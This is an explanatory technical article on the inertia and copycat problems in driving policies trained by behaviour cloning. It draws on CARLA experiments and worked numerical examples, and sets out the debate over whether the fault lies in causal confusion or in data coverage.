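# Causal confusion and the inertia problem in driving policies learned by imitation

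## Learning to drive by copying a driver

A car that has learned to drive by copying a driver can stop correctly at a red light and then fail to move when the light turns green, even though the road ahead is clear and the camera works. Researchers call this the inertia problem. The fault is in the car's policy, the learned function that turns what the car senses into steering, throttle and brake. Most researchers class it as a case of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the driver's actions in the training data without causing them. Here, the policy relies on the car's low speed. Cars that are stopped in the recordings mostly stay stopped, so the policy learns not to accelerate when its own car is stopped.

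The fault is easy to miss because the policy can still predict recorded driving well. A recording of one wait at a light may contain hundreds of frames in which the car should stay stopped and only a few in which the driver pulls away, so a policy that gets only those few wrong still has a small average error.

### Behaviour cloning

The training method behind such policies is behaviour cloning, which turns driving into a prediction exercise. An expert, either a person or a scripted program, drives while the car logs pairs of observations $o_i$ and actions $a_i$. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi$ that bring its predictions as close as possible to what the expert did:

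$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell\big(\pi(o_i;\theta),\, a_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures the distance between the predicted action and the expert's, for instance as a squared or an absolute difference. The sum has no term for collisions, traffic rules or the expert's reasons, so the policy can learn to rely on any feature of the observation that lowers it.

The formula also presupposes that the observation settles what the expert does. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this fails at a junction, where the same camera image can precede a left turn or a right turn depending on where the driver wants to go. Their answer was to give the policy a navigation command $c_i$ as well:

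$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell\big(\pi(o_i, c_i;\theta),\, a_i\big)$$

There are four commands: follow the road, or turn left, turn right or go straight at the next junction. The driver gives the commands during training, and a passenger or route planner gives them afterwards. The best version used the command to select one of several output branches in the network. It completed 88% of its trips in the simulated training town, compared with 20% for a policy with no command.

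Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) kept this second formula in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, which provides much of the early evidence on inertia. Their policy takes a single camera image and the ego speed, which is the speed of the car it controls, and outputs steering, throttle and brake. They included speed because without it a policy cannot learn whether to accelerate or brake to reach a given speed.

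Newer camera-based planners generally output waypoints, a short series of future positions, and a conventional controller operates the pedals, as Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) note in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*. In such a planner, inertia would appear as waypoints bunched at the car's current position.

### Tests on recordings and tests at the wheel

There are two ways to test a cloned policy. An open-loop test compares its predictions with recorded actions or paths, without letting it drive. In a closed-loop test, the policy controls the car, so each action affects its later observations. Open-loop tests are easy and safe to run, and the training loss is already an open-loop measure, so it is tempting to skip closed-loop tests.

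In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested how well a model's prediction error on recorded driving indicates how well it drives. They trained 45 steering models and measured both at successive stages of training. In an unseen town, among the half with the lowest prediction error, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of completed trips was only 0.39 in absolute value. Two of the models had similar prediction accuracy, but one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of its trips. The crashing model made a brief, large error in a turn, which is the kind of mistake that averaging over a long recording hides.

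Those figures concern steering alone. The scripted expert controlled the throttle and brake throughout, so none of these models could have got stuck at a light because of its own pedal outputs. Aich and colleagues later widened the comparison to speed control, longer routes and 82 model variants. The two error measures that correlated best with trip success in 2018, at about 0.65, now had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with a driving score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions. The change from trip success to driving score may explain part of the drop.

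A more basic weakness of open-loop scores is that a policy can score competitively using only navigation information and ego status (the car's own motion data, such as speed and acceleration). *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites this finding, and Aich and colleagues cite it as a warning about open-loop leaderboards. A policy without a camera cannot respond to a traffic light, so a good open-loop score is no evidence that a policy responds to one.

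Open-loop and closed-loop tests give different results partly because of covariate shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it drives. Suppose a policy steers slightly too far to the right on a straight road. In an open-loop test, the error stays small because the next frame still comes from the expert's well-centred car. In a closed-loop test, the next frame comes from a car slightly right of centre. The expert was seldom there, so the data contain few examples of steering back. The next prediction is therefore likely to be worse, and the car drifts further out.

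Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert meets can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps of its own driving. For example, with an error rate of one in a thousand and ten decisions a second, the bound over ten seconds is 10 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors did not compound. This is a worst case, and a policy that returns to familiar situations after an error will do much better.

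Recordings of a driver recovering from errors help with that. In their 2017 experiments, Codevilla and colleagues pushed the steering off course during about 12 of the 120 minutes of data collection and let the human driver correct it. They then trained on the corrections and left out the pushes. Without those 12 minutes, the success rate fell from 88% to 56% in the training town and from 64% to 22% in the unseen town.

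### CARLA, CARLA100 and NoCrash

Nearly all of these experiments took place in CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced in 2017. It renders streets with cars, pedestrians and traffic lights under varied weather, returns camera images and the car's speed, and accepts steering, throttle and brake inputs. A route planner issues the turn commands. The first release had two towns, Town 1 with 2.9 km of road for training and Town 2 with 1.4 km for testing. The simulator has since gained more towns, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes it as a standard platform.

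The original CARLA test is poorly suited to studying inertia because it let cars ignore traffic lights. The human driver whose recordings trained the 2017 policy also ignored them, so the policy had little chance to learn about waiting at a red light. Codevilla and colleagues built a new dataset and a new test for the 2019 study.

The dataset, CARLA100, holds 100 hours of driving, all in Town 1 and in four kinds of weather. The driver was a scripted expert with privileged information, since it read the exact map and positions of every car and pedestrian straight from the simulator. According to the appendix by Codevilla and colleagues, it kept to 35 km/h on straight roads and about 15 km/h in turns, and came to a full stop for a pedestrian or a leading car closer than 5 metres. It also stopped at red lights. The dataset therefore contains a lot of waiting, and a camera can in principle show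 all of the expert's reasons for it.

As in 2017, the recordings include deliberate disturbances, which here take up 20% of the time. The disturbances described are pushes to the steering, which produce examples of returning to the lane but not of a driver noticing a needless stop and moving off again.

NoCrash is the accompanying closed-loop test. It has three tasks, each with the same 25 routes: an empty town, regular traffic and dense traffic. A policy succeeds on a route if it reaches the goal within a time limit, and any collision above a fixed force ends the attempt as a failure. Each task runs under four conditions that combine the training town or Town 2 with the four training weathers or two new ones. The success rates of the study's main policy, which trained on ten of the 100 hours, give an idea of the difficulty:

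| Condition | Empty | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, training weather | 97% | 83% | 42% |
| Training town, new weather | 96% | 77% | 47% |
| New town, training weather | 66% | 49% | 23% |
| New town, new weather | 90% | 56% | 24% |

In the third row, the empty new town was 24 points harder in familiar weather than in unfamiliar weather, the opposite of what one would expect. Codevilla and colleagues note that earlier work found the same discrepancy, but they do not explain it. It is a reason to distrust conclusions that rest on a single condition.

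A rise in NoCrash success need not mean that fewer cars got stuck, because the score mixes several abilities. A car that never leaves a traffic light runs out of time and fails, while one that drives through on red still passes if it hits nothing. The main policy crossed 47% of lights on red in the empty training town.

### Where the two names come from

The term causal confusion comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). The paper illustrates it with two imagined policies that share a network design and are trained on the same recordings. The first policy sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where a lamp lights whenever the driver brakes. The second sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but the first does so by learning to brake when the lamp is on. On the road, the lamp lights only after the policy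 has braked, so when a pedestrian steps out, the lamp stays dark and the car drives on. The second policy cannot see the lamp, so it has to learn to detect the pedestrian.

The brake lamp is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in experiments. In the video game Pong, they printed the player's previous action on the screen as a small number. Policies that saw the number predicted held-out recordings better than policies that did not, but scored worse when they played. The researchers tell readers to look for this symptom, in which more information leads to worse control. In the body of the paper they call the phenomenon "causal misidentification" and give it a formal causal model, though later authors have mostly kept "causal confusion", the phrase from the title.

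Felipe Codevilla, Eder Santana, Antonio López and Adrien Gaidon named the inertia problem in the NoCrash study, also of 2019. They drew on an earlier workshop version of the causal confusion paper and set out to test whether its warning held in realistic driving. They found a link in the training data between low speed and no acceleration, which led to "excessive stopping and difficult restarting". Later papers adopted the name and the diagnosis. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) credits them with tracing inertia to spurious correlations, and *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) defines it as a special case of causal confusion.

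The lamp and the speedometer mislead the policy in the same way. A car that does not brake never lights its lamp, and a car that does not accelerate never gains speed, so in each case the policy's output keeps the misleading input in place. The lamp can be masked without losing anything a driver needs, because it is only a by-product of braking. Masking the speed would remove the most direct route to the false rule, but a driver needs to know the speed to judge, for example, how hard to brake for a stopped lorry.

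The problem has persisted since the small networks of 2019. *DriveMLP* (2026) cites a recent planner that lost nearly 10 percentage points in closed-loop tests when it received additional inputs about the car's own state. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists inertia and the copycat problem as the two best-known instances of causal confusion. In the copycat problem, a policy that sees past observations learns to repeat its previous action. The paper calls the whole family of problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning". It also notes that some earlier work attributed the trouble to covariate shift driven by feedback from the policy's own actions, rather than to causal confusion.

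## How the data teach a stopped car to stay stopped

The behaviour cloning loss weights every frame equally. At CARLA100's recording rate of ten frames a second, a 30-second wait at a red light yields 300 frames, while the half-second a driver takes to get the car moving on green yields 5.

Real driving logs are lopsided in the same way. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) report that about 2.8% of their data consists of frames in which a standing car (below 1 m/s) accelerates away within the next five seconds. Even this count is generous, because it can include frames in which the light is still red and the driver is still braking. Waiting is far more common. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), 25.6% of the 125,875 training scenarios are tagged "stopped", and the researchers had already balanced that set.

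Counting events instead of frames can hide the imbalance. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes recordings balanced by manoeuvre, yet 89% of the five-frame windows used to train the network showed straight driving, because a 30-second recording of a turn consists mostly of the approach and the exit. Similarly, a dataset with one departure for every stop is balanced by event but not by frame.

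If a policy takes ego speed as input, that number alone is therefore enough to predict the expert's action in nearly every frame. Codevilla and colleagues call the probability that a stopped car stays stopped "overwhelming" in their training data. *TransFuser* (2022), which describes a driving policy that combines camera and laser scanner data, makes the same observation and gives dense traffic as an example.

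### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. A recording has 600 frames, or one minute of driving. In 295 of them, the car is stopped at a red light and the expert brakes. In 5 frames, the light is green, the speed is still almost zero and the expert presses the throttle. In the other 300, the car is moving on green and the expert keeps pressing the throttle. The policy receives the exact speed and a reading of the light from its vision layers. That reading is correct in 95% of frames, whether the car is stopped or moving.

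A rule that uses only the light, with throttle on green and brake on red, errs whenever the light reading is wrong, which happens in 30 of the 600 frames (5%). When the light changes, this rule gets the car moving, usually on the first green frame. A rule that uses only speed, with brake when stopped and throttle when moving, errs only on the 5 frames in which the car pulls away (0.8%). Its error rate is a sixth of the light rule's, but a car that follows it never restarts after stopping.

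A network can of course use both inputs, and one might expect it to consult the light whenever the car is stopped. Sorting the frames by what the policy receives shows why that does not help:

| Car | Light as read | Frames with brake | Frames with throttle | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Red | 280.25 | 0.25 | Brake |
| Stopped | Green | 14.75 | 4.75 | Brake |
| Moving | Red | 0 | 15 | Throttle |
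| Moving | Green | 0 | 285 | Throttle |

Of the 19.5 frames where the car is stopped and the reading is green, 14.75 are red lights that the vision layers misread. Only 4.75 (24%) are real green lights with the throttle down, so the best guess is still to stay stopped. The best guess matches the speed rule in every row, so the light reading never changes the decision.

Better vision would reverse this. If the reading is correct with probability $p$, real green lights outnumber misread red ones among the stopped frames when

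$$5p > 295(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{295}{300} \approx 98.3\%.$$

The reading has to be more accurate when the wait is longer. With 595 red frames before the same departure, it would have to be correct more than 99.2% of the time.

An accuracy of 95% is a reasonable assumption. Sudhakar and colleagues trained a network to report the colour of the light, and it agreed with the car's existing perception system in about 94% of held-out frames. *Imitation Learning for End to End Vehicle Longitudinal Control with Forward Camera* (2018) notes that a front camera with a 60-degree field of view cannot even see some French traffic lights once the car has stopped at the stop line. The image then contains no direct evidence that the light is green, and braking is the best guess in every stopped frame.

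The example reduces vision to either red or green, whereas a network's internal signal is graded. A policy could in principle pull away when the evidence for green is very strong and stay stopped when it is weak, and so do better than the table suggests.

On the other hand, the network receives the speed as a number but has to learn to detect the light in the image. In the study by Codevilla and colleagues, the light occupied a small part of an image of 200 by 88 pixels. The network is therefore likely to learn the speed rule first, and after that only the frames in which the car pulls away still produce a large error. Codevilla and colleagues trained on random batches of 120 frames, which at the proportions of the example would contain one such frame on average. They also report that a network of eight convolutional layers, too small for the variety of CARLA100, fitted only the stretches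 in which the expert stands still at traffic lights.

### What the loss function adds

The table treats the action as a choice between two pedals, but most policies output a number. Let 0 stand for no throttle and 1 for full throttle, and let $q = 0.24$ be the share of throttle among the stopped frames with a green reading. If the policy outputs $m$ in all of these frames, its average absolute error is

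$$q(1-m) + (1-q)m = q + (1-2q)\,m.$$

This grows with $m$ as long as $q$ is below one half, so the best output is $m = 0$. Absolute error favours the median action, and the median frame here has no throttle at all. The average squared error is

$$q(1-m)^2 + (1-q)m^2,$$

which is smallest at $m = q$, the mean. A policy trained with squared error would therefore press the throttle about a quarter of the way.

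A quarter of full throttle may be too weak to move the car, especially uphill. The brake would also hold the car back, because the same calculation gives a brake output of 0.76 in the same frames. Some systems, including the one in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), put both pedals on one scale from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle). The mean on that scale is about −0.5, so the policy would hold the car with about half of full braking force.

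Codevilla and colleagues used absolute error because it had tracked driving performance better than squared error in the 2018 comparison of open-loop and closed-loop tests. That comparison concerned steering, where ignoring a rare extreme value may do little harm, but for the pedals of a stopped car, the rare value is the one that starts it moving. *TransFuser* also trains with absolute error, but on waypoints. Absolute error favors the median, and if the car is waiting in most of the examples, the median path ends where it began.

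### Why the car does not escape by chance

The speed rule is wrong 0.8% of the time, but all of its errors are failures to pull away, so it never gets a stalled car moving by mistake. If the errors were random, an error would occur about every 12 seconds at ten decisions a second, and the car might soon get going.

A trained policy is normally deterministic, so it gives the same output whenever it receives the same observation. If the policy brakes while the car is stopped, the speed in the next frame is again zero. In an empty street the image is almost the same too, so the policy brakes again. The light does change, but in the example this only moves the policy to another row of the table, where the best guess is also to brake. Flickering errors in the vision layers don't get the car moving either, for the same reason.

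A policy that sampled its actions in the proportions found in the data would not get stuck like this. It would press the throttle in 24% of the stopped frames with a green reading, usually within the first second of green. But it would also press the throttle in three or four frames of the red phase, when it misread the light as green and happened to sample the throttle.

Movement elsewhere in the scene could also change the policy's output. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* suggests that other vehicles can release a stalled car in this way. In new weather, its baseline network ran out of time in 20% of episodes in the empty town, 10% in regular traffic and 11% in dense traffic. (The paper's separate figures for inertia are exactly twice as high, at 40%, 20% and 22%. The first of these cannot be a share of all episodes, since 72% of those in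 the empty town succeeded.)

These figures support the idea only weakly, because many episodes in traffic end in a collision before the car has a chance to stall. Among episodes without a collision, about 22% ran out of time in an empty town, 15% in regular traffic and 26% in dense traffic. Regular traffic still looks somewhat better than an empty town, but dense traffic looks no better, perhaps because it also delays cars that have not stalled.

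*TransFuser* uses a hand-written rule to free a stopped car, rather than relying on traffic, because the trained policy might otherwise never start again. If the car has not moved for 55 seconds, which is longer than a red light is expected to last, the rule sets a target speed of 4 m/s for 1.5 seconds. A safety check cancels the movement if the laser scanner detects anything directly in front.

The link between low speed and no acceleration can also affect the car before it stops. A car slowing behind a cyclist passes through speeds at which the expert in the recordings was often about to stop. If the policy responds to the speed by withholding the throttle, the car slows further, which strengthens the response. This is probably how the false rule causes needless stops as well as failed restarts.

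### When copying fits better than driving well

A policy that also sees past frames has an even stronger shortcut, because it can infer the previous action from how the images change and repeat it. In the worked example, copying the previous action fails on only one frame of 600, the first green one, because after that the previous action is already throttle. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe the same sequence at a traffic light. A copying policy predicts every action in the recording except the switch from brake to throttle, but it never makes that switch when it drives. They observed a similar failure in a simulated running robot, whose cloned policy sometimes never started to move.

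The light has even less influence when paired with the previous action than when paired with the speed. Among frames where the previous action was the brake and the light is read as green, 14.75 are misread red lights and 0.95 are real green ones, so throttle is correct only 6% of the time. The vision layers would need to be about 99.7% accurate for throttle to be the better guess.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, turned this reasoning into a general condition. They consider the best policy that predicts the next action from past actions alone, and call the frames where it fails changepoints. A car pulling away on green is their main example. To keep the algebra simple, they give the copying policy a squared error of 1 at every changepoint, so that its training error equals the share of changepoints, $\epsilon_{CP}$. They compare this with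 the training error of the policy that would drive best, whose parameters they write as $\theta^{R*}$. Behaviour cloning will prefer copying if

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta^{R*}) > \epsilon_{CP}.$$

The best driver has some training error because images are hard to interpret, demonstrations are noisy and the network cannot represent the expert exactly. If that error exceeds the share of changepoints, copying has the lower loss. In the worked example, the light rule represents the good driver and has an error of 5%, compared with 0.17% for copying and 0.8% for the speed rule.

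Recording at a higher frame rate favors copying the previous action. At 20 frames a second instead of ten, the same minute of driving has twice as many frames but still only one in which the previous action is misleading, so the share of changepoints halves. The speed rule does not benefit, because the half-second of pulling away still makes up the same share of the frames.

Wen and colleagues call the argument "not fully rigorous or comprehensive". It assumes that training can easily find the copying policy, and it compares only two policies, although a third might fit the recordings better than copying and also drive well. This can happen in the worked example, where the shortcut is the speed rule instead of copying. If the light reading is 98.8% accurate, the light rule errs on 7.2 frames and the speed rule on 5, so the shortcut still fits better than the good driver. But a rule that presses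 the throttle whenever the car is moving or the reading is green errs on only 3.6 frames, and it restarts the car. The inequality therefore shows a risk that the policy will stall but doesn't prove that it will.

Some direct evidence suggests that learned policies follow the predicted pattern. On held-out CARLA recordings, Wen and colleagues found that a policy given several past frames predicted the expert's actions less accurately than a single-frame policy at changepoints, but more accurately everywhere else. This fits their proposal, derived from the condition above, to give changepoints more weight in the loss. It does not settle whether the underlying fault is causal, which other researchers dispute.

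Chuang and colleagues measured how much the expert's action changes from one frame to the next in CARLA100. Their action has two parts, steering and acceleration, each on a scale from −1 to 1, and they report the squared size of the change:

| Squared change in action | Share of frames |
|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 68.8% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 7.8% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 14.3% |
| 0.1 or more | 9.0% |

A squared change of 0.001 corresponds to a movement of about 0.03 on those scales, so a policy that repeats the previous action makes almost no error in more than two thirds of the frames. The 9.0% of frames with large changes include changes in steering and changes that a policy could predict from the actions before them, so this figure is not a measure of the share of changepoints. Departures from traffic lights are presumably a small part of these frames.

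Held-out recordings do not expose the shortcut, because they contain the same long waits and brief departures as the training data. Chuang and colleagues stress that the copycat problem is not over-fitting, since the error is low on both training and held-out data. In their 2020 paper, Wen and colleagues describe many earlier studies in which adding past observations improved the fit to held-out demonstrations but made the policies perform worse in use. The common practice of stopping training when the held-out error begins to rise, which Codevilla and colleagues followed, does not protect against inertia.

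### Why more data did not help

Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of CARLA100 and recorded how many episodes ended with the car stopped and not using the throttle. The share of episodes that failed because of inertia rose with the amount of training data. They saw the same trend, averaged over four training runs, in networks that had not first learned to recognise objects in photographs.

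Their breakdown of failures gives more detail for the policies trained on 10 and 100 hours. The figures below are the percentages of episodes that ran out of time, which include stalls but also other delays:

| Condition | Empty, 10 h | Empty, 100 h | Regular traffic, 10 h | Regular traffic, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, training weather | 1.3% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Training town, new weather | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
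| New town, training weather | 12.7% | 7.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| New town, new weather | 4.0% | 42.0% | 6.0% | 28.0% |

The large increase occurred only where both the town and the weather were new. In the new town with familiar weather, the figures fell slightly. The percentages are averages over three test runs, which do not capture the variation between training runs. Codevilla and colleagues show elsewhere in the study that two policies differing only in their random seed can time out at noticeably different rates. The jump from 4% to 42% is therefore good evidence that more data did not solve the problem, but a poor estimate of how much the extra data worsened it.

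The worked example shows why more data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Ten times as many recordings would contain 2,950 frames of waiting at red, 50 of pulling away and 3,000 of driving. Throttle would still be correct in 24% of the stopped frames with a green reading, so the best guess would still be to brake. The extra data would make the estimate of that percentage more precise without changing the percentage itself.

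This does not explain why stalls became more frequent. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the decline in new conditions to a lack of diversity, since all 100 hours come from one town and four kinds of weather, and adding data increases the most common behaviour faster than it increases variety. One possibility is that the larger dataset made the network's perception of lights more dependent on how the training town looks. The rates of crossing on red fit this explanation. When the data grew from 10 hours to 100, the share of lights that the policy crossed on red fell from 47% to 27% in the training town but rose from 64% to 78% in the new town and weather. If the policy can no longer interpret the lights, its most dependable remaining input is the car's speed.

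More data can help if it brings new towns, lights and viewpoints, because the vision layers may then become accurate enough for the policy to rely on them more than on the speed input. Another option is to change the proportions of different situations in the data. *Imitation Learning for End to End Vehicle Longitudinal Control with Forward Camera* limits the length of sequences in which the car is stopped behind another, on the grounds that such frames are nearly identical and add no useful information.

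In the worked example, cutting the red phase from 295 frames to 50 would leave 2.5 red frames misread as green, against 4.75 green frames read correctly. Throttle would be correct in 66% of the frames read as green, so the best policy would pull away on green. It would also press the throttle on every red frame it misread, or about 15 frames of a full 30-second wait at 95% accuracy.

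## Deciding whether the fault lies in causes or in coverage

Researchers disagree about why a cloned policy relies on its speed or its previous action. De Haan and colleagues blame a training method that ignores cause and effect. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, instead attribute the problem to ordinary covariate shift, made worse because the policy's actions feed back into its inputs. An engineer who accepts the first explanation will examine what the policy can and cannot see, while one who accepts the second will want more varied data, a larger network or a simulator.

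### The causal account

De Haan and colleagues start from a graph in which an arrow means that one thing influences another. Arrows run from the previous state and action to every part of the current state, which in a car includes the speed, the dashboard lamp and whatever is in front of the windscreen. Only the parts that truly cause the expert's current action have arrows to it, and the rest are nuisance variables.

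A nuisance variable can still correlate with the action because the same past produced both. The brake lamp is on because the driver braked a moment ago for a pedestrian, and the driver is braking now because the pedestrian is still there. Statisticians call such a common influence a confounder, and in this graph it is the previous state and action together.

An intervention sets a variable directly, regardless of what would normally determine it. In the graph, this deletes the arrows into that variable. If someone wired the brake lamp to a switch and flipped it at random, the driver would still brake for pedestrians, but the lamp would no longer predict braking.

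When the policy drives, its own actions shape the next state, so the nuisance variables no longer vary with the true causes as they did in the recordings. The policy should rely on the true causes because their arrows to the expert's action describe how the expert decides, and these don't change. De Haan and colleagues therefore treat any change of distribution as an intervention on the state $X$. A policy that correctly models $p(A \mid do(X))$, the expert's action $A$ when someone sets the state by hand, will remain accurate after the change. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that a policy can match the expert under all such interventions only if it has the right causal graph.

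Recordings alone may not reveal that graph. Standard methods of causal discovery test whether an input still carries information about the action once the past is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and a nuisance variable shared 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the test would have ruled out all three as causes. The previous state and action almost completely determine the current state, so it adds almost no information.

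A car's speed is predictable in the same way, but a traffic light turning green is not, because it doesn't depend on anything the car did. The few frames around such a change are therefore some of the only ones in a recording that show what the expert responds to.

### Experiments with the previous action as an extra input

The evidence for the causal account comes mainly from five similar experiments by de Haan and colleagues, on MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each, they trained two policies with the same network design and demonstrations, but only one saw the previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, that policy received the action as an extra number, and the other received random noise in its place.

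All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but when run in the environment, those with the extra input got less reward. Some needed many more demonstrations to catch up, and others never did. The fact that some caught up is some evidence for the coverage account, since a policy that had learned the wrong causes should not recover just from more of the same data.

Spencer and colleagues ran a similar comparison on simulated control tasks and found much less damage. They say that the weak cloning results in earlier papers, including those of de Haan and colleagues, improved once they used stronger optimisation and different networks. These are some of their average rewards after training on 25 expert runs (higher is better, so −99.6 beats −107.8):

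| Task | Expert | Cloned policy | Cloned policy with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |

The extra input did not hurt performance on MountainCar. The average fell by 13% on Ant and 17% on Walker2d, but the spread between runs was so wide (about 2,000 and 1,500 points) that these drops are weak evidence either way. The comparison also leaves out Hopper and the Atari games. It shows that the MountainCar result depends on how the network is trained, but it does not overturn the other four results.

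### The coverage account

The theoretical objection is stronger than the experimental one. Spencer and colleagues point out that the supposed confounder, the previous state and action, is there in the recordings for the policy to use. They apply a standard criterion from causal inference, under which a state $s$ and an action $a$ are free of confounding when

$$P(a \mid do(s)) = P(a \mid s).$$

If the policy receives everything the expert used, the expert does the same thing in a given state whether someone set it up by hand or it arose naturally.

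Behaviour cloning then finds the expert's policy if the data are unlimited and cover every situation, and if the network can represent what the expert does. Spencer and colleagues cite a theorem to the same effect, that imitation is always possible when expert and learner choose from the same set of policies. The theorem is from *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022), which first appeared in 2020.

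If cloning still fails, at least one of the conditions must not hold. Spencer and colleagues blame limited data, a network that cannot represent the expert, or both. In either case some error remains, and it is concentrated where the policy relies on inputs that predict the expert's actions well but depend on the policy's own actions. In their example, a car at a yellow light brakes once by mistake, the policy takes that braking as an input to its next decision, and the car brakes again.

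The causal and coverage accounts are close, as the brake lamp example shows. At the start of every stop, the driver begins to brake for a visible pedestrian while the lamp is still dark. With enough such moments in the recordings, a capable network would learn to brake for pedestrians whether or not the lamp is lit. With none, the rules "brake when the lamp is lit" and "brake for pedestrians" would fit the recordings equally well, and choosing between them would require either knowledge of the causes or new data.

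Spencer and colleagues grade imitation problems by how far the provisos fail:

- In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert, and collecting more data is enough.
- In what they call the Goldilocks regime, it cannot, but the expert at least occasionally visits every situation the policy will reach.
- In the hard regime, the policy reaches situations the expert never visited.

In the 600-frame recording, the expert is stopped at a green light in 5 frames. A stalled policy might be stopped at one in half of its frames, 60 times as often as the expert. This ratio is large but finite, so a single-frame policy that cannot represent the expert falls in the Goldilocks regime. A history policy that sees the past second is worse off. The expert never stood at a green light for a full second, so once the car has stalled there for that long, the policy's input is unlike anything in the recording.

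### Testing both accounts on the stopped car

Inertia is an awkward example for the causal account, because speed is a true cause of what a driver does. The scripted expert of CARLA100, for instance, had to use its speed to keep a steady pace. The correct graph therefore has an arrow from speed to action, and a policy can have that graph and still learn that a stopped car should stay stopped. Such a policy learns the wrong effect of speed for a combination of speed and traffic light that the recordings seldom contain, which favours Spencer and colleagues' view that the fault lies in coverage.

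Their own criterion, however, leads to a different conclusion in the 600-frame example, where the policy reads the light with 95% accuracy. The light is green in 305 of the 600 frames, and it is green in 95% of the frames that the policy reads as green. If someone stopped the car at a random moment of that minute and handed it back to the expert, the expert would therefore press the throttle in 95% of the frames with a green reading. In the recording, the expert pressed the throttle in only 24% of the frames with a stopped car and a green reading.

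Without confounding, the two probabilities would be equal, but they are far apart. The confounder is the true colour of the light, which the expert saw but the policy reads imperfectly. A car that stopped in normal driving probably stopped for a red light, whereas a stop imposed at random is no evidence of the light's colour. If the policy read the light perfectly, both probabilities would be 100% and the confounding would disappear.

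Spencer and colleagues allow for this case. They concede that a truly hidden confounder would ruin cloning even with unlimited data. The dispute over inertia therefore turns largely on how well the policy can see the light:

| What the policy knows about the light | Frames stopped at green | Result with unlimited data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Exact colour | Rare | The car restarts |
| Exact colour | None | The recordings fit restarting and staying equally well |
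| A reading that is 95% accurate | Rare, as in the example | The car stays stopped |
| Nothing | Rare | The car stays stopped |

The top row is the case most favorable to the coverage account. Rare frames do no lasting harm there, although a real network with limited data may fit them late or badly. In the third row, the data include stopped frames with a green reading (19.5 in every 600), so the policy has seen the situation and still learns the wrong response.

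The third row is still ambiguous, because two cars can stall in exactly the same way for different reasons. The reading may be poor because the network is poor, even though the light's colour is plain in the image. In that case nothing is hidden, and Spencer and colleagues would call it a limitation of the model, which better training could remove. But if the light is outside the camera's view or only a pixel wide, no training will recover its colour.

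### When the expert sees more than the policy

Hidden causes are common in driving data. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of car horns, which human drivers hear but camera-only policies do not. Such a policy may learn to associate the driver's reaction with something in the image instead. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) note that CARLA's scripted experts use privileged information to react to road users hidden from the car's sensors. They limit the expert's privileges so that it responds to things the policy can also observe.

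How much reward a clone loses depends on what the hidden fact influences. Zhang and colleagues consider drone recordings of a motorway, which show the positions and speeds of cars but not the tail lights that drivers respond to. In their toy model, the right action depends on both the tail light and the visible traffic. A clone that accelerates exactly as often as the expert in every visible situation gets an average reward of 0.5, against the expert's 1, because it accelerates at the wrong moments.

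When drivers react to things the data don't record, imitation is provably possible in general only if the observed variables block every path between the action and its outcome except the action's own effect. An unrecorded tail light opens such a path because it influences both what the driver does and how well that turns out. A traffic light outside the camera's view does the same.

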